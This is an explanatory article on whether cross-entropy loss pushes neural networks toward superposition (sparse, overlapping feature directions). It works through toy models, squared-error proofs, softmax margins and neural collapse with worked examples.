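# Does cross-entropy training push neural networks toward sparse, overlapping features?

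## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

In neural networks, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, its activations. A layer that outputs 512 numbers has 512 dimensions, and its activations for a given input are a point in 512-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations, such as that a photo contains a floppy ear or that a sentence is about music. When features outnumber dimensions, the network cannot represent them all independently, so the activity of one feature affects the values read for others.

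Overlapping features make individual neurons hard to interpret, which is a problem for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what networks compute by examining their internals. One candidate cause of the overlap is the training objective. Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. The hypothesis is that this loss pushes networks toward sparse, overlapping features through interference from weak or unimportant inputs.

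### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account. In this account, each feature i has a direction W_i in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x_1 and x_2, the activations are x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2. A later layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction.

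Real networks only partly fit this account. In their field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. The narrower definition of a feature as a direction is more useful for questions about overlap, because anyone with access to the weights can measure the angle between two directions.

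Features can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a flat sheet of paper, which has two dimensions. If two arrows are at right angles, their inner product is zero, so a reading of one feature picks up nothing from the other. No direction on the sheet is perpendicular to both, so the network can either leave out a third feature or spread all three arrows evenly, 120 degrees apart, so that their tips form an equilateral triangle. Elhage and colleagues describe this triangle as the best way to superpose three features in a plane when all three are equally important and equally rare.

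In the triangle, every pair of arrows has an inner product of −1/2. Suppose each active feature has strength 1. When only feature 1 is on, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. If the next step applies ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, the result is 1, 0, 0, which is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both on, their arrows add up to one pointing directly away from the third. The readings are then 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both active features read at half their true strength. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

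The unwanted −1/2 is interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) splits a feature's reading into two terms. For arrows of length 1, the reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over every other feature i,

where a is a feature's activation and v its direction. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the rest comes from whatever else is active, weighted by how far the directions overlap. The sign of the overlap counts too. A positive inner product makes an absent feature look present, and it is this kind that *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) classes as harmful. ReLU can remove a negative reading, though it cannot repair a signal that a negative overlap has already weakened.

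Overlap is less of a problem in a wide layer than in two dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions while keeping the overlap between any two of them small.

### Superposition is not polysemanticity

A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations. Elhage and colleagues use the word only for layers where something, usually the activation function, acts on each position separately. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Polysemanticity is different from superposition, though people often treat them as the same thing.

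A neuron can respond to more than one feature even without superposition. If the horizontal and vertical axes of the sheet of paper represent two neurons, and there are just two features, one along each diagonal, then each neuron responds to both features. There is no superposition, because the two features fit in two dimensions at right angles and do not interfere. Rotating the features by 45 degrees would line each one up with a single neuron. No rotation can give each of the triangle's three arrows its own axis, because there are only two axes.

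The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* sets out this distinction and gives three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. One is the diagonal arrangement. In another, the network represents features nonlinearly, so no fixed direction stands for them. In the third, more exotic case, a network could in principle memorise data through something like a lookup table, with no meaningful features at all. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes how random starting weights may assign two features to the same neuron and training then strengthens this overlap, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

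Counting polysemantic neurons cannot establish superposition, let alone its cause. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large language models, where they consider superposition still a hypothesis. They add that dictionary-learning methods, which decompose activations into a long list of candidate features, can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

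"Sparse representation" can refer to the data or to the neurons. Input sparsity means only a few features are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues set it in their toy models with a parameter, S, which is the probability that a given feature is absent. Their motivating example is that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Activation sparsity means only a few neurons are active on any one input.

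A representation can have sparse features without sparse neuron activations. If one arrow of the triangle points straight up, the next points down and to the left, at roughly (−0.87, −0.5). An input that contains only that second feature activates both neurons, even though no non-empty input could contain fewer features.

Input sparsity lets features overlap with little interference, because sparse features seldom occur together. If two independent features are each absent from 99% of inputs, they occur together in one input out of 10,000. Activation sparsity may instead discourage overlap. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have tried design changes in response to superposition, including limits on how many neurons can be active for a given input.

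This leaves the hypothesis ambiguous. A loss function could affect which properties of a set of photos a network represents, whether those properties are common or rare, and how many neurons fire. It cannot change how often a property, such as the presence of a dog, occurs in the photos. Evidence for any one of the three possible effects is not evidence for the others.

### Softmax, cross-entropy and squared error

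A classifier ends with one score per class, its logits. The network computes each logit as the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations with a vector belonging to that class, the class vector, often with a constant added. A language model does the same thing with tokens, the words and word-pieces of its vocabulary, as the classes. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

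p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class t:

L = −log p_t = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_t

The second form makes the gradient easy to find. Differentiate the first term with respect to z_j and the result is exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j again. The second term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the rest. Let y be the list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the whole gradient is

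∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j, or p − y for short.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works through an example in which a picture shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. The logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3. When the correct answer is chicken, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two in proportion to the probabilities wrongly assigned to cat and dog.

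Squared error is the sum, or the mean, of the squared differences between output and target. Its gradient is twice the difference, as shown in the side-by-side formulas in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025). The table applies both losses to the same chicken example. Squared error acts directly on the logits there, and its target is the list (0, 1, 0).

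| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −log p_t | Σ_k (z_k − y_k)² |
| Gradient on logit j | p_j − y_j | 2(z_j − y_j) |
| Loss at (1.0, 2.2, 0.3) | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Gradient at that point | (0.21, −0.31, 0.10) | (2.0, 2.4, 0.6) |
| Loss with every logit doubled | 0.11 | 15.92 |
| Loss with 1 added to every logit | 0.37 | 10.53 |

When the correct class is chicken and its logit is 2.2, cross-entropy raises the logit, while squared error lowers it toward its target of 1.

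The bottom two rows matter most for overlap. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so interference that adds the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it, while squared error penalizes that interference. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as the logits grow after the classifier has the right answer. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and its largest rival. It is 1.2 in this example, and doubling the logits doubles it. If a set of weights classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the final layer drives the cross-entropy loss toward zero without ever reaching it. Squared error has a fixed target, so it stops falling once the outputs reach that target.

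Comparisons between the losses need some care because squared error can be applied to the logits, as in the table, or to the probabilities after a softmax. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues have no classes, and squared error there measures how well the network reconstructs a list of feature values. An experiment that replaces softmax and cross-entropy with squared error on raw outputs removes the softmax as well as the logarithm.

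### What makes a feature important

In those toy models, importance is a number the experimenter chooses. The loss is Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where x_i is the true value of feature i, x′_i is the network's reconstruction and I_i is the importance. One experiment uses 20 features with I_i = 0.7^i, so the loss weights the squared error by 0.7 for the first feature and by about 0.0008 for the last.

Ordinary training has no list of importance weights. The post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* explains these weights as a stand-in for how much representing a feature lowers the loss in a full-sized model. In an image classifier, for example, a dog detector would probably lower the loss more than a detector of dark backgrounds.

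How often a feature occurs is a large part of this. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantified the effect in a simple case, a classifier trained on cross-entropy with many classes, some much more common than others. The loss contains no importance weights, but training follows the average gradient over all examples, so each class's p − y term is multiplied by that class's frequency. They proved that the time needed to learn a class is roughly log K divided by its frequency, where K is the number of classes, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long. Without noise, the speed of learning also scales with the squared length of the class's average input, so halving that length cuts the speed to a quarter.

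This proof gives the hypothesis limited support, for two reasons. Tsiolis and colleagues gave each class its own input direction, perpendicular to the others, so their proof explains where importance comes from but not why features overlap. They also found that classes are learned in a similar order, but more slowly, when squared error replaces cross-entropy and the softmax is kept, so learning common classes first is not unique to cross-entropy.

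*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model in which features occur at different frequencies, and it treats a feature's frequency as its relative importance. Trained language models show some sign of the same dependence on frequency. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of how linearly a model represents a relation help predict how often the relation's objects occurred in the training data. The average error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale, roughly a factor of eight, compared with 4.2 for predictions from ordinary language-modelling measures. This is a correlation, and it concerns linearity, not how much the representation's directions overlap.

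A feature's usefulness is harder to determine than its frequency, because a feature can look unimportant at one position and still lower the loss overall. Language models contain features that look redundant for predicting the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces such features to particular components of the training gradient, including the influence of features on tokens further ahead.

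"Unimportant" thus covers inputs that are rare or weak, and inputs that are common and strong but contribute little to prediction. A rare feature seldom interferes with other features. But a dark background may appear in half of all photos, and if its direction overlaps with that of an important feature, it interferes every time it appears.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis combines four claims, and each could be true without the rest:

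- Features overlap. The test is to find the directions and measure the angles between them.
- The features are sparse, in one of the senses above. The test is to count how often each feature occurs, or how many neurons are active per input.
- The loss is the cause. This calls for training the same network on the same data with only the loss changed.
- Interference from low-importance inputs is the route. Here an experimenter would have to vary the strength, frequency or usefulness of those inputs with the loss held fixed, and see whether the directions move.

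Some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more classes than dimensions. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 logits from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes more than 128,000 from 4,096. That many class vectors cannot all be perpendicular, whatever the loss. But the loss can influence how they are arranged and whether rare classes get a usable direction at all. Cross-entropy is not necessary for overlap, since Elhage and colleagues obtained superposition with importance-weighted squared error, sparse inputs and a ReLU. It could still be sufficient in cases where squared error is not, or make the overlap stronger.

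According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare or low-importance features can be packed into superposition with less penalty, while important ones tend to get cleaner directions. This better-known claim is about which features overlap. The hypothesis requires a stronger claim about the route, that interference from those minor features causes the network to arrange its directions as it does.

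No publication appears to state all four claims together, though some cover parts of the hypothesis, so it is best treated as an open question with no author to credit. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil argue that cross-entropy gives a network an incentive to use superposition and squared error does not, but every feature in their experiments is equally likely, so they don't test unimportant inputs. The post *expanding the scope of superposition* proposes that networks mix features together when cross-entropy is combined with weight decay or layer normalisation, two ways of keeping a network's numbers small. However, its networks have more neurons than features, and the mixing makes them less sparse.

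## Why does squared error alone give no reason for features to overlap?

In a purely linear network with uncorrelated, equally important features, the best overlapping arrangement has the same squared error as the best non-overlapping one, so overlap is worthwhile only when something else favors it. Linda and Phil's claim that squared error gives no incentive for superposition is therefore compatible with the superposition that Elhage and colleagues found under that loss, because their toy models also have a ReLU and sparse inputs.

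### The toy model

The model compresses a list of T feature values into D dimensions, where D is smaller than T, and then tries to recover the list. The inputs are synthetic, and each feature that is present has a random strength between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions W_i, turns the list x into activations Wx. To read the features back, the model takes inner products with the same directions, adds a constant called the bias to each, and applies the ReLU:

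x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the importance-weighted squared error. This decoder is tied, meaning that the same directions are used to write and read the features. An untied decoder has separate weights for reading.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, without the ReLU. Leave out the bias and suppose that the features are uncorrelated, average zero and vary equally. The expected loss is then proportional to

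Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum, called feature benefit, reaches zero when every feature's arrow has length 1. The second, called interference, is zero when all the arrows are perpendicular. Squaring removes the sign, so a negative overlap adds as much to this sum as a positive one of the same size.

A linear model might have to represent three features, with importances 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343, in two dimensions. Dropping the third feature gives a loss of 0.343. Representing all three as length-1 arrows pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle gives a loss of 0.767 from interference. Shortening the arrows to about 0.82 minimizes the triangle's loss, but only to 0.511. No arrangement has a loss below 0.343. With D dimensions, the linear model therefore keeps the D most important features and drops the rest, and Elhage and colleagues found that this solution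 does not depend on how sparse the inputs are.

If all three features have importance 1, dropping one gives a loss of 1, and so does the shortened triangle. Dropping a feature gave a lower loss in the earlier example only because the third feature was less important than the others.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short argument that, in the tied linear model with equal importance, overlapping features can never achieve a lower loss than giving D features a dimension each. W lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. Each eigenvalue contributes at most 1, and at most D are nonzero, so the sum is at most D. Giving D features a dimension each reaches this maximum.

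### Proof of the tie

A real network's output layer has its own weights, so a better decoder might be able to use the overlap. To check this, let the decoder be any matrix U, and let the inputs be the T one-hot lists, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, all equally common.

1. Put the T inputs side by side as columns. They form the identity matrix, so the activations are W and the outputs are UW.
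2. Row j of UW contains the readings of feature j across all T inputs. It is a weighted sum of the D rows of W, so it must lie in the D-dimensional space that those rows span, whatever U is.
3. The target for row j is row j of the identity matrix. The closest point to it in that space is its orthogonal projection, the foot of the perpendicular. The best decoder therefore gives UW = P, where P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W is the projection matrix.
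4. The remaining error is the identity minus P, which is itself a projection, onto the T − D dimensions that the layer loses. The squared entries of a projection matrix add up to the number of dimensions it projects onto, so the total squared error is T − D.

The proof requires only that W has rank D, meaning that its columns span all D dimensions. It does not depend on the angles between the features. Step 3 is ordinary least squares, and *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) gives the same projection formula. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any uncorrelated features of equal variance: no linear decoder can bring the squared error below (T − D) times that variance, and every full-rank W reaches this minimum with the best decoder.

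With three features and two dimensions, the layer loses one direction in the three-dimensional space of feature values. Elhage and colleagues classify arrangements of features by this lost direction. If the unit vector v points in this direction, the squared error on input i is v_i², and the three squared errors always add up to 1.

| Arrangement | Columns of W | Lost direction | Error on inputs 1, 2, 3 | Total |
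|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Three arrows 120° apart | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Feature 3 dropped | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 3 duplicated | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1, −1)/√2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Lopsided | (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) | (2, 1, −1)/√6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 |

In the triangle, the decoder reconstructs input 1 as (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). In the duplicated arrangement, inputs 2 and 3 have the same encoding, so the decoder returns (0, 1/2, 1/2) for both.

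The arrangement of features changes which inputs carry the error, but squaring the errors keeps the total the same, which other powers do not. If the loss were the fourth power of each error, the total loss would be 1/9 for the triangle, 1/4 for the duplicated pair and 1 for the dropped feature, because a higher power penalises concentrated errors more. A fourth-power loss is one of the alternatives that Linda and Phil trained with.

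Linda and Phil had worked out the triangle and the tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) and found the same loss as for non-overlapping features. From these cases they conjectured, without a proof, that every full-rank embedding would match that loss when exactly one feature is active. One of their calculations seemed to contradict this. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, their method gives an error of about 0.909 per input for random directions, compared with 0.900 for non-overlapping features. They suggested that the gap arose because they had scaled every reading by the same factor, and the proof confirms this. A common factor is generally not the best decoder for random directions, and the gap closes once each reading has its own weights.

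### Conditions for the tie

When importances differ, the loss with the best decoder is Σ_i I_i (1 − P_ii), where P_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the projection. These entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D. The loss is lowest when the D most important features have an entry of 1 and the rest have 0, so the rest have no direction. The same happens to the rarest features if some one-hot inputs are more common than others. In this setting, the hypothesis about unimportant inputs fails because the network drops the unimportant features, so they cannot interfere with anything.

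A bias adds a constant to each reading, which works like adding a row of ones to W. This lowers the total error to T − D − 1, unless that row already lies in the space spanned by the other rows. For three one-hot inputs in two dimensions, the triangle then has zero error, and so does the arrangement with a dropped feature, since feature 3 is on exactly when the other two are off. The duplicated pair still has an error of 1. A bias therefore rules out some arrangements, but it does not favour overlap over dropping a feature.

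The condition that features be uncorrelated matters most, because correlation gives even a linear network a reason to overlap them. For example, a network might have one dimension to store two features, each with variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.8. Storing only the first feature and predicting the second from it leaves a total squared error of 0.36, while storing their sum leaves 0.20. Squared error alone therefore favours having both features share a single direction.

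This is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses it as the linear baseline for features whose correlations form a circle. A ReLU network trained on the same data kept the circular arrangement when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six or more, it had pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 12 dimensions, it could reconstruct the input almost perfectly, and every feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others.

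Even with correlated data, squared error does not determine a unique solution. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) points out that the solution can be rotated freely within the subspace it keeps, which leaves the angles between features unchanged. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no subspace is better than any other, so squared error does not determine the angles either.

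Independent features can also act as if they were correlated when their averages are not zero and the model has no bias to account for them. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who replicated the toy-model results, exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension without a bias. When both features were important and seldom absent, he found a solution in which they point the same way, each with a weight of about 0.71. The features' values are never negative, so their averages are positive, and the shared direction captures those averages. If both features are always present, the loss is 0.083 when they share the direction and 0.333 when one is dropped.

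### What the ReLU and sparse inputs change

To see why the full toy model behaves differently, Elhage and colleagues group the loss by how many features are active. As inputs become sparser, most of them contain either no active features or just one. Inputs with none only penalise positive biases. When exactly one feature is active, at full strength, the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

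This loss has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the ReLU removes the penalty for negative overlap. A triangle of length-1 arrows with no bias has zero loss on these inputs, while dropping a feature still adds that feature's importance to the loss. The T − D proof no longer applies, because ReLU outputs need not lie in the space spanned by the rows of W.

The ReLU helps only when few features are active. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two independent features that point in opposite directions in one dimension, each present with probability p. With a linear decoder, this arrangement has an expected error of p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature and guessing the average for the other. With a ReLU, errors occur only when both features are present, because they cancel and the decoder outputs 0 for both. The expected error is then 2p², which is lower than p(1 − p) only when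 p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, overlapping the features with a ReLU gives an error of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for storing just one. At p = 0.5, it gives 0.5, compared with 0.25.

A positive overlap is harder to remove. If five equally spaced arrows of length 1 point to the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring arrows overlap by 0.31, so an active feature causes false readings for its neighbours. A negative bias can push those readings below zero. Removing them completely while keeping a full-strength feature's reading at 1 takes a bias of about −0.45 and arrows of length 1.2. But the bias also lowers weak signals, so a feature at half strength reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

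Elhage and colleagues saw these trade-offs when they trained the model on five features of differing importance in two dimensions:

- With dense inputs, the two most important features had perpendicular directions and the other three had none.
- At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two opposed pairs, known as antipodal pairs, and the fifth had no direction.
- At 90% sparsity, all five features formed a pentagon.

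The loss function was the same throughout, and only the sparsity of the inputs changed.

In a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions, overlap began among the less important features and spread to the most important ones as the inputs became sparser. The loss formula suggests a different explanation from the hypothesis, though the pattern looks like the one it describes. The loss from interference depends on I_j, the importance of the feature being misread, so an unimportant feature adds more loss by disturbing an important feature than by disturbing another unimportant one. This is a reason to keep unimportant features away from important ones, and it explains why overlap starts among the less important features without requiring interference from unimportant inputs to be the cause.

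Features can also overlap when they are all equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sets every importance to 1 in the same model, and features overlap once the layer represents more of them than it has dimensions.

Overlap can also help with nonlinearities other than a ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner used an odd power, such as the cube, and inputs that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the network gains nothing from making overlaps negative. Cubing works by shrinking small readings, so 0.2 becomes 0.008, while 1 stays at 1. They proved that, for very sparse inputs and enough features, overlap can lower the loss by an amount of order pD³, compared with at most order pD without overlap, where p is the probability that a feature is active and D is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions and more than 1,000 features, the reduction is roughly a hundred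 times larger with overlap, up to constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

### Which overlapping arrangements work

Two theory papers from 2026 describe the overlapping arrangements in more detail. Both build on the toy model, and neither depends on cross-entropy.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, start from a measure that Elhage and colleagues introduced, a feature's dimensionality:

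|W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

A feature's dimensionality is 1 if it has a dimension to itself, 1/2 if it belongs to an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. The sum across all features can be at most D, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with squared error, each with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the sum was close to D throughout.

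They then proved that if the total is exactly D, every feature must be an eigenvector of WWᵀ, which means that multiplying its direction by this matrix stretches it without turning it. The features fall into groups, one for each stretching factor, and features in different groups are perpendicular. Within its own subspace, each group forms a tight frame, a set of arrows that covers every direction equally. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair along the remaining axis. Their dimensionalities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

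The proof uses the same projection P as the argument for the tie. Each feature's dimensionality is at most P_ii, and the P_ii sum to D, so if the dimensionalities also sum to D, each must equal its P_ii. The theorem doesn't explain why features overlap, because D perpendicular arrows of equal length, with every other feature dropped, also form a tight frame and reach a total of D. Ivanov and colleagues observed that trained models come close to this total but didn't prove that they must. At high sparsity, a few features spread across several groups.

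In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ask when overlapping features can be read correctly. They keep the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b) but replace squared error with a yes-or-no test. Every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the output passes if it is positive for exactly the features that are present.

Their main theorem covers features that are each present independently with probability p. It sets the bias to

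b_i = −½|W_i|² − p Σ_{j≠i} W_i · W_j

The first part places the threshold halfway between absent and present, and the second subtracts the average interference. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature i is then

|W_i|²(x_i − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j)(x_j − p)

The first term is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. The second is the interference minus its average, so the output is correct whenever this difference is smaller than half of |W_i|² for every feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities to show that the output is very likely to be correct if the directions are unit vectors that form a tight frame with small overlaps, and if the expected number of active features is well below D/log T.

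The theorem takes W as given, so it explains how a network can tolerate overlap, but not whether training would produce it. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features is harder to get and holds only up to about √D active features, even in an equiangular tight frame, where every pair of arrows overlaps by the same absolute amount. In one such frame, with 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap has size 1/7. A single fixed bias is enough to read any combination of up to three active features correctly, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a case with six.

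## What does cross-entropy reward when there are more classes than dimensions?

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so a network with more classes than dimensions can reach a low loss with overlapping class vectors, as long as, for each class, some hidden state makes that class's logit the largest. Merging two classes leaves a loss that increasing the weights cannot remove, and dropping a class usually does too. Under squared error, merging or dropping classes gives the same loss as overlapping them.

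Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_t) expresses the loss in terms of these differences:

L = log(1 + Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k − z_t))

A logit of −8 for a wrong class adds 64 to the squared error, but it lowers the cross-entropy loss compared with a logit of 0. Even a logit of 3 for a wrong class adds only about 0.001 to the cross-entropy loss if the correct class has a logit of 10.

### Five classes in a plane

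Suppose a classifier has five equally common classes and a last hidden layer with two dimensions. Its class vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance r from the centre, and the hidden state for each class equals that class's vector. The correct logit is r², the two neighbouring classes have logits of r² cos 72°, and the other two have logits of r² cos 144°. The margin between the correct logit and the next largest is r²(1 − cos 72°), or about 0.69r².

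At r² = 10, the logits are 10, 3.09, 3.09, −8.09 and −8.09. The correct class gets a probability of 99.8%, and the loss is about 0.002. Increasing r further brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

If two of the classes share a vector instead, their logits are always equal, so neither can get more than half the probability. The loss on each is at least ln 2, so the mean loss over the five classes is at least (2/5) ln 2, about 0.277, however large r is. A bias doesn't help, because favouring one of the two classes raises the other's loss by at least as much as it lowers the favoured one's.

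The network could also drop the fifth class by giving it a zero vector and put the other four at the corners of a square. The fifth logit is then always 0. The other four logits always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or higher, and the fifth logit can tie for the highest but never exceed all the others. The loss on the fifth class is therefore at least ln 5, which makes the mean loss at least 0.322.

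The table compares these arrangements without a bias, using the best hidden states for each loss. The squared errors follow from the earlier proof that every full-rank arrangement has a total error of T − D, which is 5 − 2 = 3 here.

| Arrangement of the class vectors | Lowest total squared error | Lower limit of the mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pentagon | 3 | 0 |
| Two classes share a vector | 3 | 0.277 |
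| Four in a square, fifth dropped | 3 | 0.322 |

If a single class has a zero vector, a bias can still make it the predicted class whenever the hidden state is close to zero. This doesn't work for two such classes, because their vectors are identical and the hidden state can't affect which of them scores higher.

Any five distinct directions in the plane can bring the loss close to zero, though uneven spacing requires longer vectors than the pentagon's even spacing. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that, in a classifier without a bias, a class can never have the largest logit if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other class vectors. In a plane, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. No point on a circle lies inside the convex hull of other points on that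 circle, so five vectors of equal length and distinct directions can each have the largest logit for some input. Among 150 language and translation models, Grivas and colleagues found classes that can never have the largest logit in 13, all of them translation models, and only for infrequent tokens.

### A hundred classes on a circle

With 100 classes evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, and the margin shrinks to about 0.002r². At r² = 10, the classifier still makes no mistakes, because each class has the largest logit for its own hidden state. But the correct class gets a probability of only about 8%. The loss is about 2.5, compared with 4.6 if all 100 classes had the same probability.

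Bringing the loss down to the pentagon's 0.002 takes an r² of about 3,500. When the number of classes K is large, 1 − cos(2π/K) is close to 2π²/K², so r² has to grow with K². Overlap in two dimensions is therefore possible for any number of classes, but it requires very large weights or hidden states.

### Neural collapse: when the classes fit

Longer vectors keep lowering the loss, so there is no best arrangement unless their length is limited. Applying weight decay only to the class vectors is not enough because, as *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out, shrinking them and enlarging the hidden states by the same factor reduces the penalty without changing the logits.

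In *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Lu and Steinerberger (2020) gave every class vector and hidden state a length of 1 and assumed the network could produce any hidden state for any input. They proved that with K classes and at least K − 1 dimensions, the loss is lowest when the vectors form a simplex, in which every pair of vectors has the same inner product, −1/(K − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

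Their proof uses the convexity of the exponential function in two steps:

1. For a given average of the wrong logits, the sum of their exponentials is lowest when they are all equal. One large overlap costs more than the same amount of overlap spread over many classes.
2. A similar inequality across the classes shows that the loss is lowest when the class vectors add up to zero. Unit vectors that add up to zero and have equal inner products must form a simplex.

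Trained networks come close to this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets with the same number of images per class. They kept training well after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The hidden states for each class converged to a single point, the class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approached a simplex, and the class vectors lined up with them. The networks also came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

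A simplex has larger margins than perpendicular vectors of the same length, K/(K − 1) instead of 1. Cross-entropy therefore favours some negative overlap even when the layer has enough dimensions to make all the class vectors perpendicular. The margin is 50% larger for three classes, 11% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* that squared error with suitable weight decay also leads to a simplex if the output layer has a bias. They also proved that without a bias it leads to perpendicular vectors if there are at least K dimensions.

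### Generalised neural collapse: when they do not

A simplex of K vectors needs K − 1 dimensions, so it doesn't fit when there are more than D + 1 classes in D dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied what replaces it. They too required all class vectors and hidden states to have length 1, which they call a spherical constraint. They divided the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. A low temperature has the same effect as long vectors, so the pentagon with r² = 10 corresponds to τ = 0.1.

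Each wrong class adds exp(−gap/τ) to the sum inside the loss, where τ is the temperature and the gap is how far the correct logit is above the wrong one before division by τ. Suppose two wrong classes have gaps of 0.5 and 0.6. The class with the smaller gap adds about 2.7 times as much to the sum at τ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as much at τ = 0.01. As the temperature approaches zero, only the smallest gap in the whole training set matters. Jiang and colleagues call the task of making this gap as large as possible the hardmax problem, and proved that the arrangements that minimise cross-entropy approach solutions to it.

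With the class vectors fixed, the largest possible margin for class k is the distance from w_k to the nearest point in the convex hull of the other class vectors. The hidden state that achieves this margin points in the direction from that nearest point to w_k. In a pentagon of unit vectors, the margin is the distance from a corner to the line joining its two neighbours, which is 1 − cos 72° ≈ 0.69, as before.

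A softmax code is an arrangement of unit vectors that maximises the smallest of these distances. Jiang and colleagues proved that the class vectors in any solution of the hardmax problem form a softmax code, and that every softmax code gives a solution. In two dimensions, the softmax codes are the regular polygons. With up to D + 1 classes, they are simplexes, so ordinary neural collapse is a special case.

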